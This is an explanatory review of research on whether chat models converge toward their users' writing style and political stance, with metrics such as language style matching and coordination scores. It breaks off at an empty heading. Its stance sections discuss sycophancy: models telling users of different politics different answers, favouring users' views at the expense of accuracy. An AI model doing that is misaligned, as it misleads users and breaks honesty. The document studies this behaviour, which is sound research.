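# Do language models converge toward the people they talk to, as human speakers do?

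## How people adjust their speech to their listeners

Accommodation is the adjustment people make to their speech or writing to suit a conversation partner. A doctor who has just read a scan tells the patient that he has a blood clot in his calf, that tablets will stop it growing, and that he should come back at once if he gets short of breath. Then she rings a colleague and says "distal DVT, starting apixaban". The finding is the same, but she changes her vocabulary, the length of her sentences and how much she leaves unsaid. Speakers sometimes adjust the content as well. Someone describing an acquaintance to a person who dislikes him tends to dwell on the unflattering parts.

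Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write differently to different people. Whether they do so in the way human speakers do depends partly on why people adjust their speech, which psychologists and linguists still disagree about after half a century of research. Their disagreement matters here because a chat model could share one of the human causes and lack any counterpart to another.

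### Accommodation theory

The most developed account of how people adjust their speech to their listeners is communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and his collaborators have been extending since the 1970s. *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* (Giles, 2016) begins with a woman who could only whisper because of a temporary illness. People whispered back to her, although their own voices were fine. This is convergence, a form of accommodation in which speakers become more like their partner. In divergence, they become less like their partner. Giles uses the term maintenance for keeping to one style whoever is listening.

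The classic example of divergence is an experiment by Richard Bourhis and Giles (1977), described in *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991). People who were learning Welsh, and who cared about being Welsh, sat in a language laboratory and answered survey questions from a man with a very English accent. When he asked why they were bothering with a "dying language with a dismal future", they answered in broader Welsh accents than they had used for an earlier, neutral question, and some of them brought in Welsh words. One woman was silent for a while, then gently conjugated a rude verb into her microphone. Maintenance, in which speakers keep to their usual speech, can be just as deliberate. When Bourhis had a woman ask bilingual pedestrians in Montreal for directions in French, nearly half of the native English speakers answered in English.

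Speakers can converge partly or fully. Someone who normally talks at 100 words a minute and meets a partner who talks at 200 may speed up to 200 or only to 150. Speakers can also converge on some features of speech while diverging on others, so a claim that someone converges is incomplete unless it specifies the feature. In a study by Frances Bilous and Robert Krauss that Giles cites, women talking with men moved toward the men's utterance length, interruptions and pauses, but away from them on laughter and on the short "mm-hm" sounds that listeners make.

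Giles separates social motives for adjusting speech from practical ones. People tend to like those who resemble them, so a speaker who wants approval has a reason to converge, and one who wants to show loyalty to a group has a reason to diverge from outsiders. There is decent evidence for both. Speakers who scored high on a need for social approval moved further toward their partners' loudness and pause lengths than low scorers did, and interviewees diverged from their interviewers when experimenters told them to act dislikeable. The practical motive is clarity. It explains why the doctor uses plain words with her patient, which need not be convergence, because she chooses words he can follow whether or not he talks that way himself. Speakers may even diverge for the sake of clarity, as when a therapist talks less to get a patient to talk more.

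More convergence is not always better. Giles and Philip Smith found that listeners heard a speaker who matched them on pronunciation, speech rate and content all at once as patronising, but responded more favourably to one who matched only rate and content. The theory uses the term over-accommodation for adjustment that the listener perceives as excessive. Because this depends on the listener's perception, word counts and pitch measurements alone cannot identify it. Giles and colleagues describe research on nurses who used baby talk with elderly patients in institutions, some of whom did not need such help. Patients who could still look after themselves found it demeaning, but others with much lower abilities found the same baby talk comforting.

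### Audience design

Giles mostly considers a speaker and one partner, while the linguist Allan Bell includes everyone who can hear the speaker. In *Language style as audience design*, Bell (1984) argues that "style is essentially speakers' response to their audience". The standard view at the time, William Labov's, was that style depends on how much attention speakers pay to their own speech. Some of Bell's best evidence comes from New Zealand public radio, where the same newscasters read the news for two stations from the same studios, sometimes alternating through the day. All four newscasters he compared used the standard pronunciation of "t" between vowels more often on the station with the higher-status audience. The topic, the room and presumably the care they took were the same, so the remaining explanation is the difference in audience.

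Bell sorts listeners by three things: whether the speaker knows they are there, accepts them as part of the conversation, and is talking to them.

| Role | Speaker knows they are there | Speaker accepts them as participants | Speaker addresses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | yes | yes | yes |
| Auditor | yes | yes | no |
| Overhearer | yes | no | no |
| Eavesdropper | no | no | no |

Bell hypothesized that listeners affect a speaker's style less the less directly they are involved in the conversation. An eavesdropper has no effect, because speakers can't adjust to a listener they don't know about. Bell had figures comparing addressees with auditors, who are part of the group but not spoken to directly. Derek Bickerton had recorded a Hawaiian man, "Sailor", whose speech ranged from creole to standard English. On three grammatical features, Sailor shifted an average of 62 percent toward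 the standard when Bickerton interviewed him, compared with when he chatted with a friend. The shift was 29 percent when Bickerton merely joined a group of Sailor's friends. In Swedish recordings, the shift was 28 percent when the addressee was an outsider and 12 percent when a stranger was an auditor. In a Northern Irish village, one speaker's "-ing" endings shifted 61 percent toward the standard when the speaker addressed an English outsider and 37 percent when the outsider only listened. One of the same speaker's vowels shifted 26 percent in the first case and not at all in the second. Bell wondered whether the effect halves at each step away from the addressee but called this "pure supposition", which seems right given how few speakers the figures are based on.

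On his account, the gradient exists because speakers depend on their hearers' understanding and goodwill, and depend most on the people they are addressing. Outer listeners can matter a lot when the stakes change. In East Sutherland in Scotland, a group of Gaelic speakers of any size would switch to English when one person who spoke no Gaelic joined them, since continuing in Gaelic would have excluded that person. In 1976 Jimmy Carter, then running for president, ended an interview with *Playboy* by talking about lust in terms such as "screw" and "shack up". The words suited the interviewer, and probably the magazine's regular readers, but they upset religious supporters who would not have read the magazine and whom a candidate for national office could not treat as eavesdroppers.

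Bell also asked whether speakers respond to who the listener is, to the general style of the listener's speech, or to how often the listener uses a particular form. He thought speakers probably respond to all three, and he cited a study that isolated the first. Leslie Beebe had bilingual Chinese-Thai children talk with two interviewers, both native speakers of standard Thai, one of them ethnically Chinese. With the Chinese interviewer, the children used more Chinese-influenced vowels, adjusting to how they assumed the interviewer spoke and moving away from how the interviewer actually spoke. Similarly, when the radio newscasters were on the higher-status station, they moved toward Received Pronunciation, a British accent that their listeners admired in a broadcaster but did not speak themselves.

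### Alignment without a motive

Giles and Bell both think speakers have a reason to adjust their speech, even if they are unaware of it. The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod think most adjustment needs no such reason. They call two speakers aligned when both have the same mental representation at some level, such as a word, a grammatical construction or a picture of the situation under discussion. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004), they argue that alignment arises through a priming mechanism that is largely automatic and takes almost no effort.

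Garrod and Pickering (2004), in *Why is conversation so easy?*, explain how alignment works using two speakers, Nicola and Harry. Nicola's sentence activates words and constructions in Harry's mind as he works out what she means. People use the same representations for understanding and speaking, so those words and constructions are already active when Harry's turn comes, and he is more likely to use them. Alignment at one level, such as meaning, also strengthens alignment at others, such as grammar. People are more likely to produce the odd phrase "the sheep that is red" after hearing "the goat that is red" than after "the door that is red", because sheep and goats are close in meaning.

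Pickering and Garrod's favourite evidence comes from a game in which two players, each looking at a maze on a separate screen, tell each other where they are. Some pairs came to describe positions by shapes in the maze ("right indicator"), while others counted along paths ("two along, two up"). Partners ended up with the same scheme, almost always without discussing it. A player could use one scheme for speaking and another for understanding the partner, but this would be a lot of work. They therefore treat reasoning about the partner's mind as a fallback for when priming and quick repairs have failed.

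This fits well with adjustments too small for anyone to plan. People match each other's rates of articles, pronouns and prepositions, and Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025) note in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models* that speakers process such words quickly and mostly unconsciously. It also helps explain why people who are quarrelling would still align, since they have to understand each other to quarrel.

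Pickering and Garrod's priming account fits less well with the other findings. Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, object that it ignores the flexible adjustments people make for particular partners. Krauss and Pardo (2004), in *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?*, want to add processes that are less automatic than priming but not deliberate. Several of the cases above are hard to explain by priming. An English accent should have primed English sounds in the Welsh learners, but their speech became less English. Beebe's children moved toward vowels that their interviewer was not using. The newscasters could not have been primed by their radio audience, because they could not hear it.

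Garrod and Pickering allow that a speaker's goals can inhibit or promote alignment, and point out that people mimic gestures more when they want to build rapport. The two views therefore look compatible. Speakers would move by default toward whatever they have just heard, and social aims would strengthen or reverse that tendency. It is still unclear how much of ordinary convergence depends on social aims. The question is interesting for language models because copying from the preceding text requires no idea of a listener, whereas adjusting to a listener who has supplied nothing to copy requires at least some information about who that listener is.

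### Tailoring the message itself

The findings so far mostly concern how people talk, but a 1978 experiment by the psychologists E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes examined what people say. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the procedure. Participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be interpreted kindly or unkindly, such as behaviour that one person calls thrifty and another stingy. They then had to describe him to a listener, who would try to identify him from the description. The experimenters told each participant beforehand whether the listener liked or disliked the man.

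Participants all read the same essay about a man, then wrote favourable descriptions of him for a listener who liked him and unfavourable ones for a listener who did not. When they later tried to recall the original essay, their recollections were biased in the same direction as their descriptions, even when they were first asked to recall it two weeks later. Psychologists call this the "saying-is-believing" effect. Participants who expected to write a description but never did showed no such bias, so knowing the listener's attitude was not enough to produce it.

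Echterhoff and colleagues then showed that people can tailor a description to a listener without the memory effect following. The effect disappeared when participants learned, after sending their description, that the listener had failed to identify the man, and it was also absent when the listener belonged to an out-group. The researchers traced the difference to trust. People came to believe their slanted description when they trusted the listener's judgement of others, and otherwise seem to have treated it more like politeness. A person can therefore shift a message toward a listener with or without changing their mind, and the message alone doesn't show which happened.

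This is the closest human counterpart to a chatbot that gives liberals and conservatives different answers, but the resemblance is limited. Unlike a voter asked about abortion, the participants had no prior opinion and were judging a stranger on deliberately ambiguous evidence. A study by Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) comes somewhat closer. It asked people to pass on the main points of a speech about legalising marijuana to a peer who seemed to share or reject their views. The summaries tilted toward the view the listener supposedly held, but the speakers were still relaying someone else's argument rather than stating their own position.

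### Register and stance

Speakers can adjust their register and their stance. Register is the style of a text apart from its claims, including its formality, length, vocabulary, grammar, and number of pronouns and articles. Stance is the position a text takes on a question, and research on language models mostly studies political stance, from left to right. The doctor changed only her register between her two conversations and kept the same diagnosis, while Higgins and Rholes's participants changed their verdict on a man, which is a change in stance.

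Speakers can also converge completely in language while distancing themselves through what they say. Giles and colleagues recall French Canadian shoppers in Montreal in the 1970s who used fluent English to ask English-speaking shop assistants for a French-speaking assistant instead. Someone who measured only the shoppers' language would have recorded friendly accommodation, and someone who read only the request might have missed the convergence.

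The line between register and stance is not always clear. Choosing "stingy" over "thrifty" changes the vocabulary but also expresses a judgement, and political language has many such pairs. A workable test is whether the change in wording would lead a reader who believed the text to believe something different about the subject. A model that explains the same tax policy to a teenager in short words and to an accountant in long ones has changed only its register. If it tells one of them that the policy is fair and the other that it is not, it has also changed its stance, even if the prose is otherwise similar.

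### How chat models come to answer people

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Before any further training, it is called a base model or pretrained model. Given half a conversation, a base model will continue it, and all the text so far, including the other party's wording, can affect what it writes. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which means training it further on requests paired with suitable answers. Many then add preference training, in which people or other models compare possible answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

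The company or programmer who deploys a model can also steer it without any training, usually through the system prompt. This is a block of text that comes before the user's first message and that the user often does not see. It may contain a persona instruction, which gives the model a character, role or manner, such as that of a cheerful tutor. A humanlike instruction is a persona instruction to talk or behave like a person that assigns no political views. A user cue, by contrast, is anything that gives the model information about the user, such as a stated identity, an opinion, loaded wording or a stored profile.

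Researchers have applied both halves of the literature on human speakers to language models. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) use Giles's idea of accommodation to ask whether models converge on the user's style. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) draw on Bell and on Higgins and Rholes to study models' political answers.

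AI researchers usually call the second kind of adjustment sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or favour the user's views at the expense of accuracy or consistency. It would be sycophantic to tell a worried patient with a clot that he has none because he clearly hopes so, but not to explain the clot in plain words or match a user's chatty tone. Törnberg and Schimmel think it plausible that preference training reinforces sycophancy, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. That would resemble Giles's approval motive, except that the approval came from raters during training rather than from the person in the conversation.

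## How convergence is measured

Researchers measure convergence by how far a model's text has moved toward the user's. For register, they mostly count small grammatical words, while for stance they compare the model's answers with and without a user cue. The register measures are harder to interpret than they look, and two of the most popular can give opposite results for the same conversation.

### Function words

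Function words are articles, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words that hold sentences together and mean little on their own. Researchers usually count them with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into categories using fixed lists. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) uses a list of 451 words from nine LIWC categories: articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, common adverbs, personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, negations, prepositions, and quantifiers such as "few" and "many".

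Speakers can often swap one function word for another without changing the message much, so these words reflect style more than subject. People differ in how often they use function words, but each person's rates stay fairly constant (Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank, 2016, *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*). Scholars have used these patterns to work out who wrote a disputed text.

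People also pick up function words from each other, mostly without noticing. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee describe an experiment in which Levelt and Kelter telephoned shopkeepers and asked "At what time does your shop close?" The shopkeepers were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "Five o'clock".

Some function words are poor evidence of convergence. Doyle and colleagues point out that one speaker's "you" is the other speaker's "me". A chatbot that replies to a question about "my code" will write about "your code", even if it follows the user's style closely.

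### Language style matching

Language style matching (LSM) compares how often two speakers use each category of function word. If a and b are the percentages of their words that fall into a category, the score for that category is

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

and the overall score is the average across categories. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that articles make up 4 percent of one speaker's words and 8 percent of the other's. The difference is 4 and the sum is 12, so the score is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. Rates of 1 and 2 percent would give the same result, because only the ratio matters.

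Durandard and colleagues average the scores for eight categories and add 0.0001 to the denominator so that the formula still works when neither text contains any words from a category. Two texts with no negations then get a perfect score on negation, while two texts score 0 if only one of them contains a negation. In short messages, one or two words can therefore move a score from one extreme to the other, so they mostly pool everything each speaker wrote in a conversation before comparing.

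According to LIWC's developers, most human conversations score between 0.83 and 0.94, and pairs of ordinary texts that are not conversations score between 0.75 and 0.88. A score of 0.80 would therefore be low for a conversation. Durandard and colleagues caution that the medium and the speakers' relationship also affect the score, so scores from a chat log and a speed date are not directly comparable.

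A more basic limitation is that LSM can't show which speaker adapted to the other, or whether either did, because swapping a and b leaves the score unchanged.

### The coordination score

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee wanted to know whether a word in one message makes the same kind of word likelier in the very next one. They were studying film scripts, to see whether screenwriters make characters converge even though the writers gain nobody's approval by it (they do). For a speaker A, a replier B and a feature such as negation, the coordination score is

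P(B's reply has the feature | A's message has it) − P(B's reply has the feature)

The first term is how often B uses the feature when replying to messages that contain it, and the second is how often B uses it in all replies to A. For example, if B uses a negation in 70 percent of replies to messages with a negation and in 50 percent of replies overall, the score is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A score of zero means A's use of the feature made no difference, and a negative score means B diverged from A.

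This measure scores each speaker's convergence toward the other separately. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, chose it for logs of real ChatGPT conversations because a symmetric measure would have mixed the user's adjustments with the model's. She also applied it to the 100 most common nouns in each collection, keeping only nouns with a synonym where possible, so that each one reflected a choice of words.

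An ordinary correlation would also count a mismatch when B uses a feature that A did not. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee think this is a mistake. If A's whole message is "What?", which contains no article, B hasn't failed to accommodate by using one.

The table shows both scores for three invented pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, LSM is based on the share of messages that contain a negation instead of the share of words that are negations.

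| Pair | A uses negation | B uses it after A does | B uses it after A does not | B overall | LSM | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical fixed habits | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| B always does the opposite | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.50 |
| B responds, but has different habits | 20% | 80% | 55% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The speakers in the first row had no effect on each other. They were alike before they met, perhaps because they come from similar backgrounds. Researchers call this kind of similarity homophily. Doyle and colleagues use the second row's pattern as an extreme case in which LSM is near perfect even though B avoids everything A does. They also simulated 500 pairs of speakers who began with the same habits, varying how strongly the repliers adjusted to their partners. LSM was highest when the repliers did not adjust at all, because any adjustment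 moved a replier's overall rate away from the partner's.

Real speakers rarely start out identical, so convergence can raise their LSM. But LSM alone can't distinguish convergence from homophily. A chatbot that writes every answer in the same polished prose will get a high LSM with users who already write that way. As the third row shows, a chatbot could also react to its user in every message and still get a low LSM because its own habits are so different from the user's.

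### Ceilings and long replies

The coordination score is also flawed, because its possible range depends on how common the feature is. If B uses a preposition in 90 percent of replies, the score can't exceed 0.10.

A coordination score also depends on how often the first speaker uses the feature being measured. *Investigating the Sources of Linguistic Alignment in Conversation* (Doyle and Frank, 2016) gives an example in which Alice sends ten messages with a pronoun and ten without. Bob uses a pronoun in eight of his replies to the first ten and five of his replies to the others. His score is his rate after Alice's pronoun messages minus his overall rate, or 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. If Alice had used pronouns in 90 percent of her messages and Bob had responded at the same rates, his overall rate would be 77 percent and his score only 0.03, although he would be just as responsive to her.

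Doyle and colleagues solve this by comparing odds. Bob's odds of using a pronoun are 4 to 1 after Alice uses one and 1 to 1 after she doesn't, no matter how often she uses them. Their statistical model works with the logarithm of these odds. For pairs who exchanged only a few messages, it bases its estimates partly on the rest of the data.

Long replies cause a similar problem. Suppose that one word in twenty is an article, about the rate Doyle and Frank found in telephone conversations, and that articles are scattered at random. A ten-word reply then has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one, a 50-word reply has a 92 percent chance, and a 200-word reply is practically certain to. Chatbot answers often run to hundreds of words, and answers that long will almost always contain an article whatever the user wrote. The user's score also becomes less reliable, because there are hardly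 any chatbot messages without articles to compare against. Anyone using this score to compare a model's convergence with its user's should therefore check the length of both sides' messages.

Doyle and Frank avoid the ceiling by measuring the share of a reply's words that belong to the category. In simulations with replies of one to 50 words, this method recovered the true amount of convergence at every length, while the method that only checks whether a message contains the feature did not. In tweets and telephone calls, they found that people mostly repeated particular words, with little sign that hearing "the" made someone more likely to say "a". Scores for whole categories may therefore partly measure repetition of individual words.

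### Length as a confound

Longer messages tend to get longer replies, and longer texts contain more of almost everything. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, note that this alone could make people seem to converge on words whose second letter is "r". They examined 51,498 utterances from US Supreme Court hearings and over 30,000 from Wikipedia editors' discussions. They measured how much knowing whether a message contains a feature helps predict whether the reply contains it, then repeated the calculation taking the reply's length into account.

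Most of the apparent convergence disappeared. In lawyers' replies to judges, the link between message and reply became about five times weaker for articles and auxiliary verbs, and nearly seven times weaker for impersonal pronouns. In judges' replies to lawyers, the link fell to practically zero for five of the eight word categories.

Matching a partner's message length is also a kind of convergence. To check that it was real, Gao and colleagues shuffled one speaker's replies within each conversation. This preserves the topic and how talkative each person is, but breaks the connection between a message and its reply. Length matching dropped, so people were adjusting from turn to turn. Some function-word matching also survived a similar test in at least one of the two collections.

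Message length can also affect findings about social power. Earlier researchers reported that people converge more toward powerful partners, such as judges and Wikipedia administrators. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, tested this with a regression that used three factors to predict whether a reply would contain a linguistic feature: how often the previous message used it, how powerful the previous speaker was, and how long the message was. With length included, the extra convergence toward powerful speakers disappeared on Wikipedia and reversed in the Supreme Court, though replies still converged toward the messages before them.

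Xu and colleagues suspect that the earlier result arose because power and utterance length are related, though the two were only weakly correlated in their data. Adjusting for length could also hide a real effect if powerful people influence their partners partly through how long they speak.

### Word overlap and the choice of comparison

The simplest way to measure convergence is to count how many words in a reply also appeared in the message. If Alice says "I like to cook" and Bob replies "We love to eat", one of his four words is a repeat. Blevins and colleagues report the opposite, token novelty, which is the share of words in the reply that are new. They count repeated proper nouns separately. Word overlap captures things that function-word measures miss, such as whether a chatbot adopts the user's name for a bug. But it also counts words that are repeated only because of the topic,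 such as "Lisbon" in an answer to a question about Lisbon.

Some overlap also happens by chance. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, estimated how much by pairing people's turns with random turns from other conversations. In one of their examples, a woman's complaint that her friend never gets off the phone scored 0.21 for shared grammatical structure with the real reply, and 0.38 with "no but at home what do they speak", taken from an unrelated conversation. Across two collections of everyday British speech, people used their partner's grammatical structures in the next turn less often than chance would predict, after controlling for repeated words. This result is hard to reconcile with Pickering and Garrod's theory of automatic priming. Because unrelated turns also overlap, a raw overlap score above zero is not evidence of convergence.

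In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) adapted the comparison with random partners to chatbots. If a user's fifth message resembles the chatbot's fourth, the user may have moved toward the chatbot, or the chatbot may already have moved toward the user. They therefore ran the comparison in both directions. They compared each user message with the chatbot's previous message and with a random chatbot message from another conversation, then did the same for the chatbot's messages. If the gap in similarity between real and random partners widens over the conversation, this suggests that the speaker is still converging.

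Random partners are usually discussing something else, so the topic may still explain part of the gap between real and random partners. The random draws also add noise. Two versions of Chen and colleagues' analysis of whether users kept converging gave p-values of 0.056 and 0.003, on either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers repeated the test with ten different sets of draws to check the result. Blevins points out that a growing gap is compatible with a flat coordination score, because a speaker who responds equally strongly to each message may still grow more like the partner as the conversation goes on.

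Researchers can control for topic by comparing messages within one conversation. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee measured convergence between a message and the partner's second reply, instead of the first. Convergence was lower for every category of function word, even though the topic had probably not changed, so a shared topic could not explain all of the convergence in first replies.

None of these comparisons shows how much a person would have converged in the model's place. Blevins and colleagues took existing conversations between two people and had a model write one person's turns from the sixth onward. They then compared each of the model's replies with what the person had written at that point. This human control lets researchers identify over-convergence, where a model converges more than people do on the same measure. It does not show whether a user would find the reply patronising.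 The setup is also somewhat artificial, because the other speaker's lines come from the original conversation and don't respond to what the model writes.

Even with a human control, a model's general habits can look like convergence. In one of Blevins and colleagues' examples, a customer says "I will take ten." The human replies by offering "some baby's breath", while a base model asks about delivery. Only the human used a quantifier ("some"), so the model matches the customer more closely. But this model underused quantifiers to a similar extent whether or not the previous message contained one. Conversely, an instruction-tuned model that uses conjunctions everywhere will seem to converge too little.

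### Measuring a change in stance

Stance shift is a model's stance score after a user cue minus its score on the same question without the cue. As with the coordination score, the subtraction controls for the model's usual behaviour. A left-leaning model that agrees with a left-leaning user has converged only if its answer is further left than it would have been without the cue.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) score political stance from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). They show a model a short news item containing evidence for both sides and ask for its opinion in at most 200 words. They then repeat the request with the same news item, adding a description of the user's political type, a first-person statement of the user's opinion, or both, so they can attribute any change in stance to the added information.

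In an invented example, a model scores −2 with no cue, +1 for a conservative user and −4 for a progressive user. Relative to the no-cue score, its shifts are +3 and −2. Directional susceptibility is the shift for the conservative user minus the shift for the progressive user, so here it is 3 − (−2) = 5. A positive value means the model gives users answers closer to their own side.

The no-cue score cancels out of this calculation, since the distance from −4 to +1 is 5 wherever the model started. This is useful because the no-cue score may not be neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model answering a bare political questionnaire may already be inferring who is asking and adjusting its answers to that person. If they are right, the −2 in the example partly reflects that inference, and we can't safely conclude that conservatives move the model more than progressives do. The total of 5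 would still stand. But if both cues pushed a model two points to the left, its directional susceptibility would be zero even though it responded to both, so it helps to report the two shifts separately as well.

Researchers also differ in how they score answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) take their no-cue questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia, and put answers on a five-point scale. They argue that audits should report how far a model's stance moves as well as where it starts. They also count how often a change of wording makes the model switch sides, because a large average shift may never cross the midpoint. Törnberg and Schimmel compare the model's distribution of answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. They use Wasserstein distance, roughly how far answers would have to move along the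 scale to turn one distribution into the other, and count the questions on which the model is closer to Democrats. A model that starts much nearer to one party could move a long way without changing that count.

Questionnaires are easy to score, but language models tend to agree with whatever statement they receive. This tendency, called acquiescence, can look exactly like political convergence. If "agree" is worth 4 points out of 5, a model that always agrees scores 4 on a statement favouring immigration. For a statement opposing immigration, researchers reverse the scale so that high scores always mean support, and the same answer scores 2. The model appears to lean one point from the midpoint of 3 toward each speaker, although its answers reflect no view on immigration. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore describe their multiple-choice results for such statements as differences in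 agreement rather than pure changes of position, and they also collect free-text answers.

The other test changes only the terms within a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". A habit of agreeing should affect both versions equally. But the terms are not exact synonyms, so a model might answer differently partly because the question's meaning has changed slightly.

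Multiple-choice answers also can't show what a model leaves out. For example, a model might tell two users that a policy has costs and benefits but spell out the costs to only one of them. Fu and colleagues therefore use free text and have three other language models judge it. The judges score the stance and flag replies that ignore trade-offs, use loaded wording, omit one side's facts or make moral judgements that go beyond the evidence.

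The judges agree closely on where models stand without a cue, with rank correlations of at least 0.91 (1 means identical rankings). They agree less about the shifts, which are the focus of the study. The correlations are at least 0.62 for shifts caused by the user's political type alone and range from 0.38 to 0.76 for shifts caused by political type and opinion together. Fu and colleagues assume that any political bias in the judges stays roughly the same across conditions and so cancels out in the subtraction. They also checked a small subset of the scores against human ratings. However, two of the three judges are among the 13 models tested, so they graded some of their own answers.

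The assumption of constant bias could also fail if a model picks up its user's vocabulary. A reply that repeats a conservative user's phrase "job-killing regulations" might score further to the right than one that makes the same recommendation in neutral words. The phrase carries a judgement, so some of the difference may be a real change in stance, but a judge that reacts mainly to wording would exaggerate that change.

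## Whether models match their users' style

Chat models adjust their style to a user's writing, and on several measures they adjust more than people do. But they also have strong habits of their own, so their prose can adjust to the user's and still look quite different. Some of the apparent matching comes from the topic and the length of the answers. In the newest controlled test, from October 2026, deployed chatbots wrote nearly the same standard English whether or not the request was informal.

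### Models in place of a human speaker

Blevins and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people by having models take over one side of existing human conversations. They tested sixteen models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The conversations came from film scripts, interviews on the American radio network NPR, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues that learners of English wrote.

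The table covers 48 cases, one for each pairing of the 16 models with the three collections. It shows how often the models' replies were significantly closer to the preceding message than random utterances were, and how often they were significantly closer than the original human replies were.

| Measure | Closer than random utterances | Closer than human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 81% of cases | 62.5% |
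| Token novelty (fewer new words) | 85% | 79.2% |
| Repeated proper nouns | 100% | 35.4% |
| Function words, by category | 37.5% to 87.5% | 10.4% to 56.25% |

In 38 of the 48 cases, the models reused more of their partner's words than people did. The percentages count statistically significant differences of any size. People also sometimes converged little themselves, which made them easier to exceed. In the film scripts, human replies matched the partner's use of function words better than random utterances did for only one of nine kinds, and DailyDialog was the only collection in which people matched message length better than chance.

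The length result depends on the researchers cutting off every reply at 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average turn had 11 words in the films, 13 in DailyDialog and 48 on NPR. A chatbot free to write several paragraphs would do much worse at matching the length of an 11-word message.

In the NPR interviews, the models matched the length of the previous turn more closely than people did, but often reused fewer of its words. Interviewers tend to ask short questions and guests to give long answers, so a good guest shouldn't match the interviewer's length. The models' closer match in length may just mean that they played the part less well.

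Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first reply with all five turns before it. Human replies resembled the same speaker's earlier turns more than the partner's. On most measures, the models likewise wrote more like the speaker they had taken over from than like that speaker's partner. Proper nouns were an exception, since the models repeated far more of them from the latest message than people did. A chatbot starting a new conversation is in a different position because it has no earlier turns of its own to continue.

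### ChatGPT in real conversations

WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations between ChatGPT and users who agreed to share them. Blevins analysed 5,000 of the English conversations and samples in seven other languages. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. For comparison, she used DailyDialog and a chat channel where people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system. The table gives some of her coordination scores.

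| Feature | ChatGPT toward users | Users toward ChatGPT | DailyDialog speakers | Ubuntu speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words, average | .068 | .035 | .036 | .020 to .022 |
| Negations | .213 | .081 | −.005 | .011 to .012 |
| Prepositions | .022 | .018 | .030 | .019 |
| Nouns | .442 | .141 | .132 | .103 to .104 |

ChatGPT's average score was about twice its users' for function words and three times theirs for nouns, while users scored much like people talking to each other. ChatGPT also outscored its users in all eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Its function-word averages ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian, but the languages are hard to compare. The Italian dictionary covers only five of the nine categories, including quantifiers, which have an unusually high score of .337. The conversations between people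 were all in English, so ChatGPT can be compared with them only in English.

Even in English, negations account for much of the gap between ChatGPT's function-word average and that of the DailyDialog speakers. Without negations, ChatGPT's average falls to .050 and the speakers' rises to .041. The speakers scored higher than ChatGPT on articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers.

The difference in message length also complicates the comparison between ChatGPT and its users. The coordination score can be rewritten as

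score = P(A's message lacks the feature) × [P(B uses it | A did) − P(B uses it | A did not)]

because B's overall rate is a weighted average of the two rates in the brackets. As in the example of Alice and Bob's pronouns, B's score shrinks as A uses the feature more often. Suppose that 30 percent of users' messages and 70 percent of ChatGPT's contain a negation, and that each side is 20 points likelier to use one after the other has. ChatGPT's score is then 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 and the users' is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, although both sides are equally responsive. The figures are invented, but the real imbalance in length is large. In a sample of WildChat conversations with the later model GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues found a median of 18 words in users' messages and 271 in the model's.

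Message length also affects the comparison with human conversations. By Blevins's totals, messages average about 213 tokens in WildChat, 20 in the Ubuntu channel and 14 in DailyDialog. Long replies almost always contain articles and prepositions, which holds down the scores for those words, but they also give a model more chances to repeat a rarer word that the user has just used. ChatGPT's high scores for nouns and negations and low scores for prepositions mostly fit this pattern. Its score for auxiliary verbs does not, because they are common and ChatGPT still scored .033 on them, against .015 for DailyDialog speakers. Length therefore probably explains only part of ChatGPT's lead.

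Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that the model adapts more than its users do. Across ten kinds of function word, real partners were more similar than random ones by .068 when GPT-4o replied to users and by .037 when users replied to GPT-4o. (Blevins's .068 is on a different scale.) Each comparison pairs one user message with one model message, so the imbalance in length should affect both directions about equally.

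### Low style matching in the same collection

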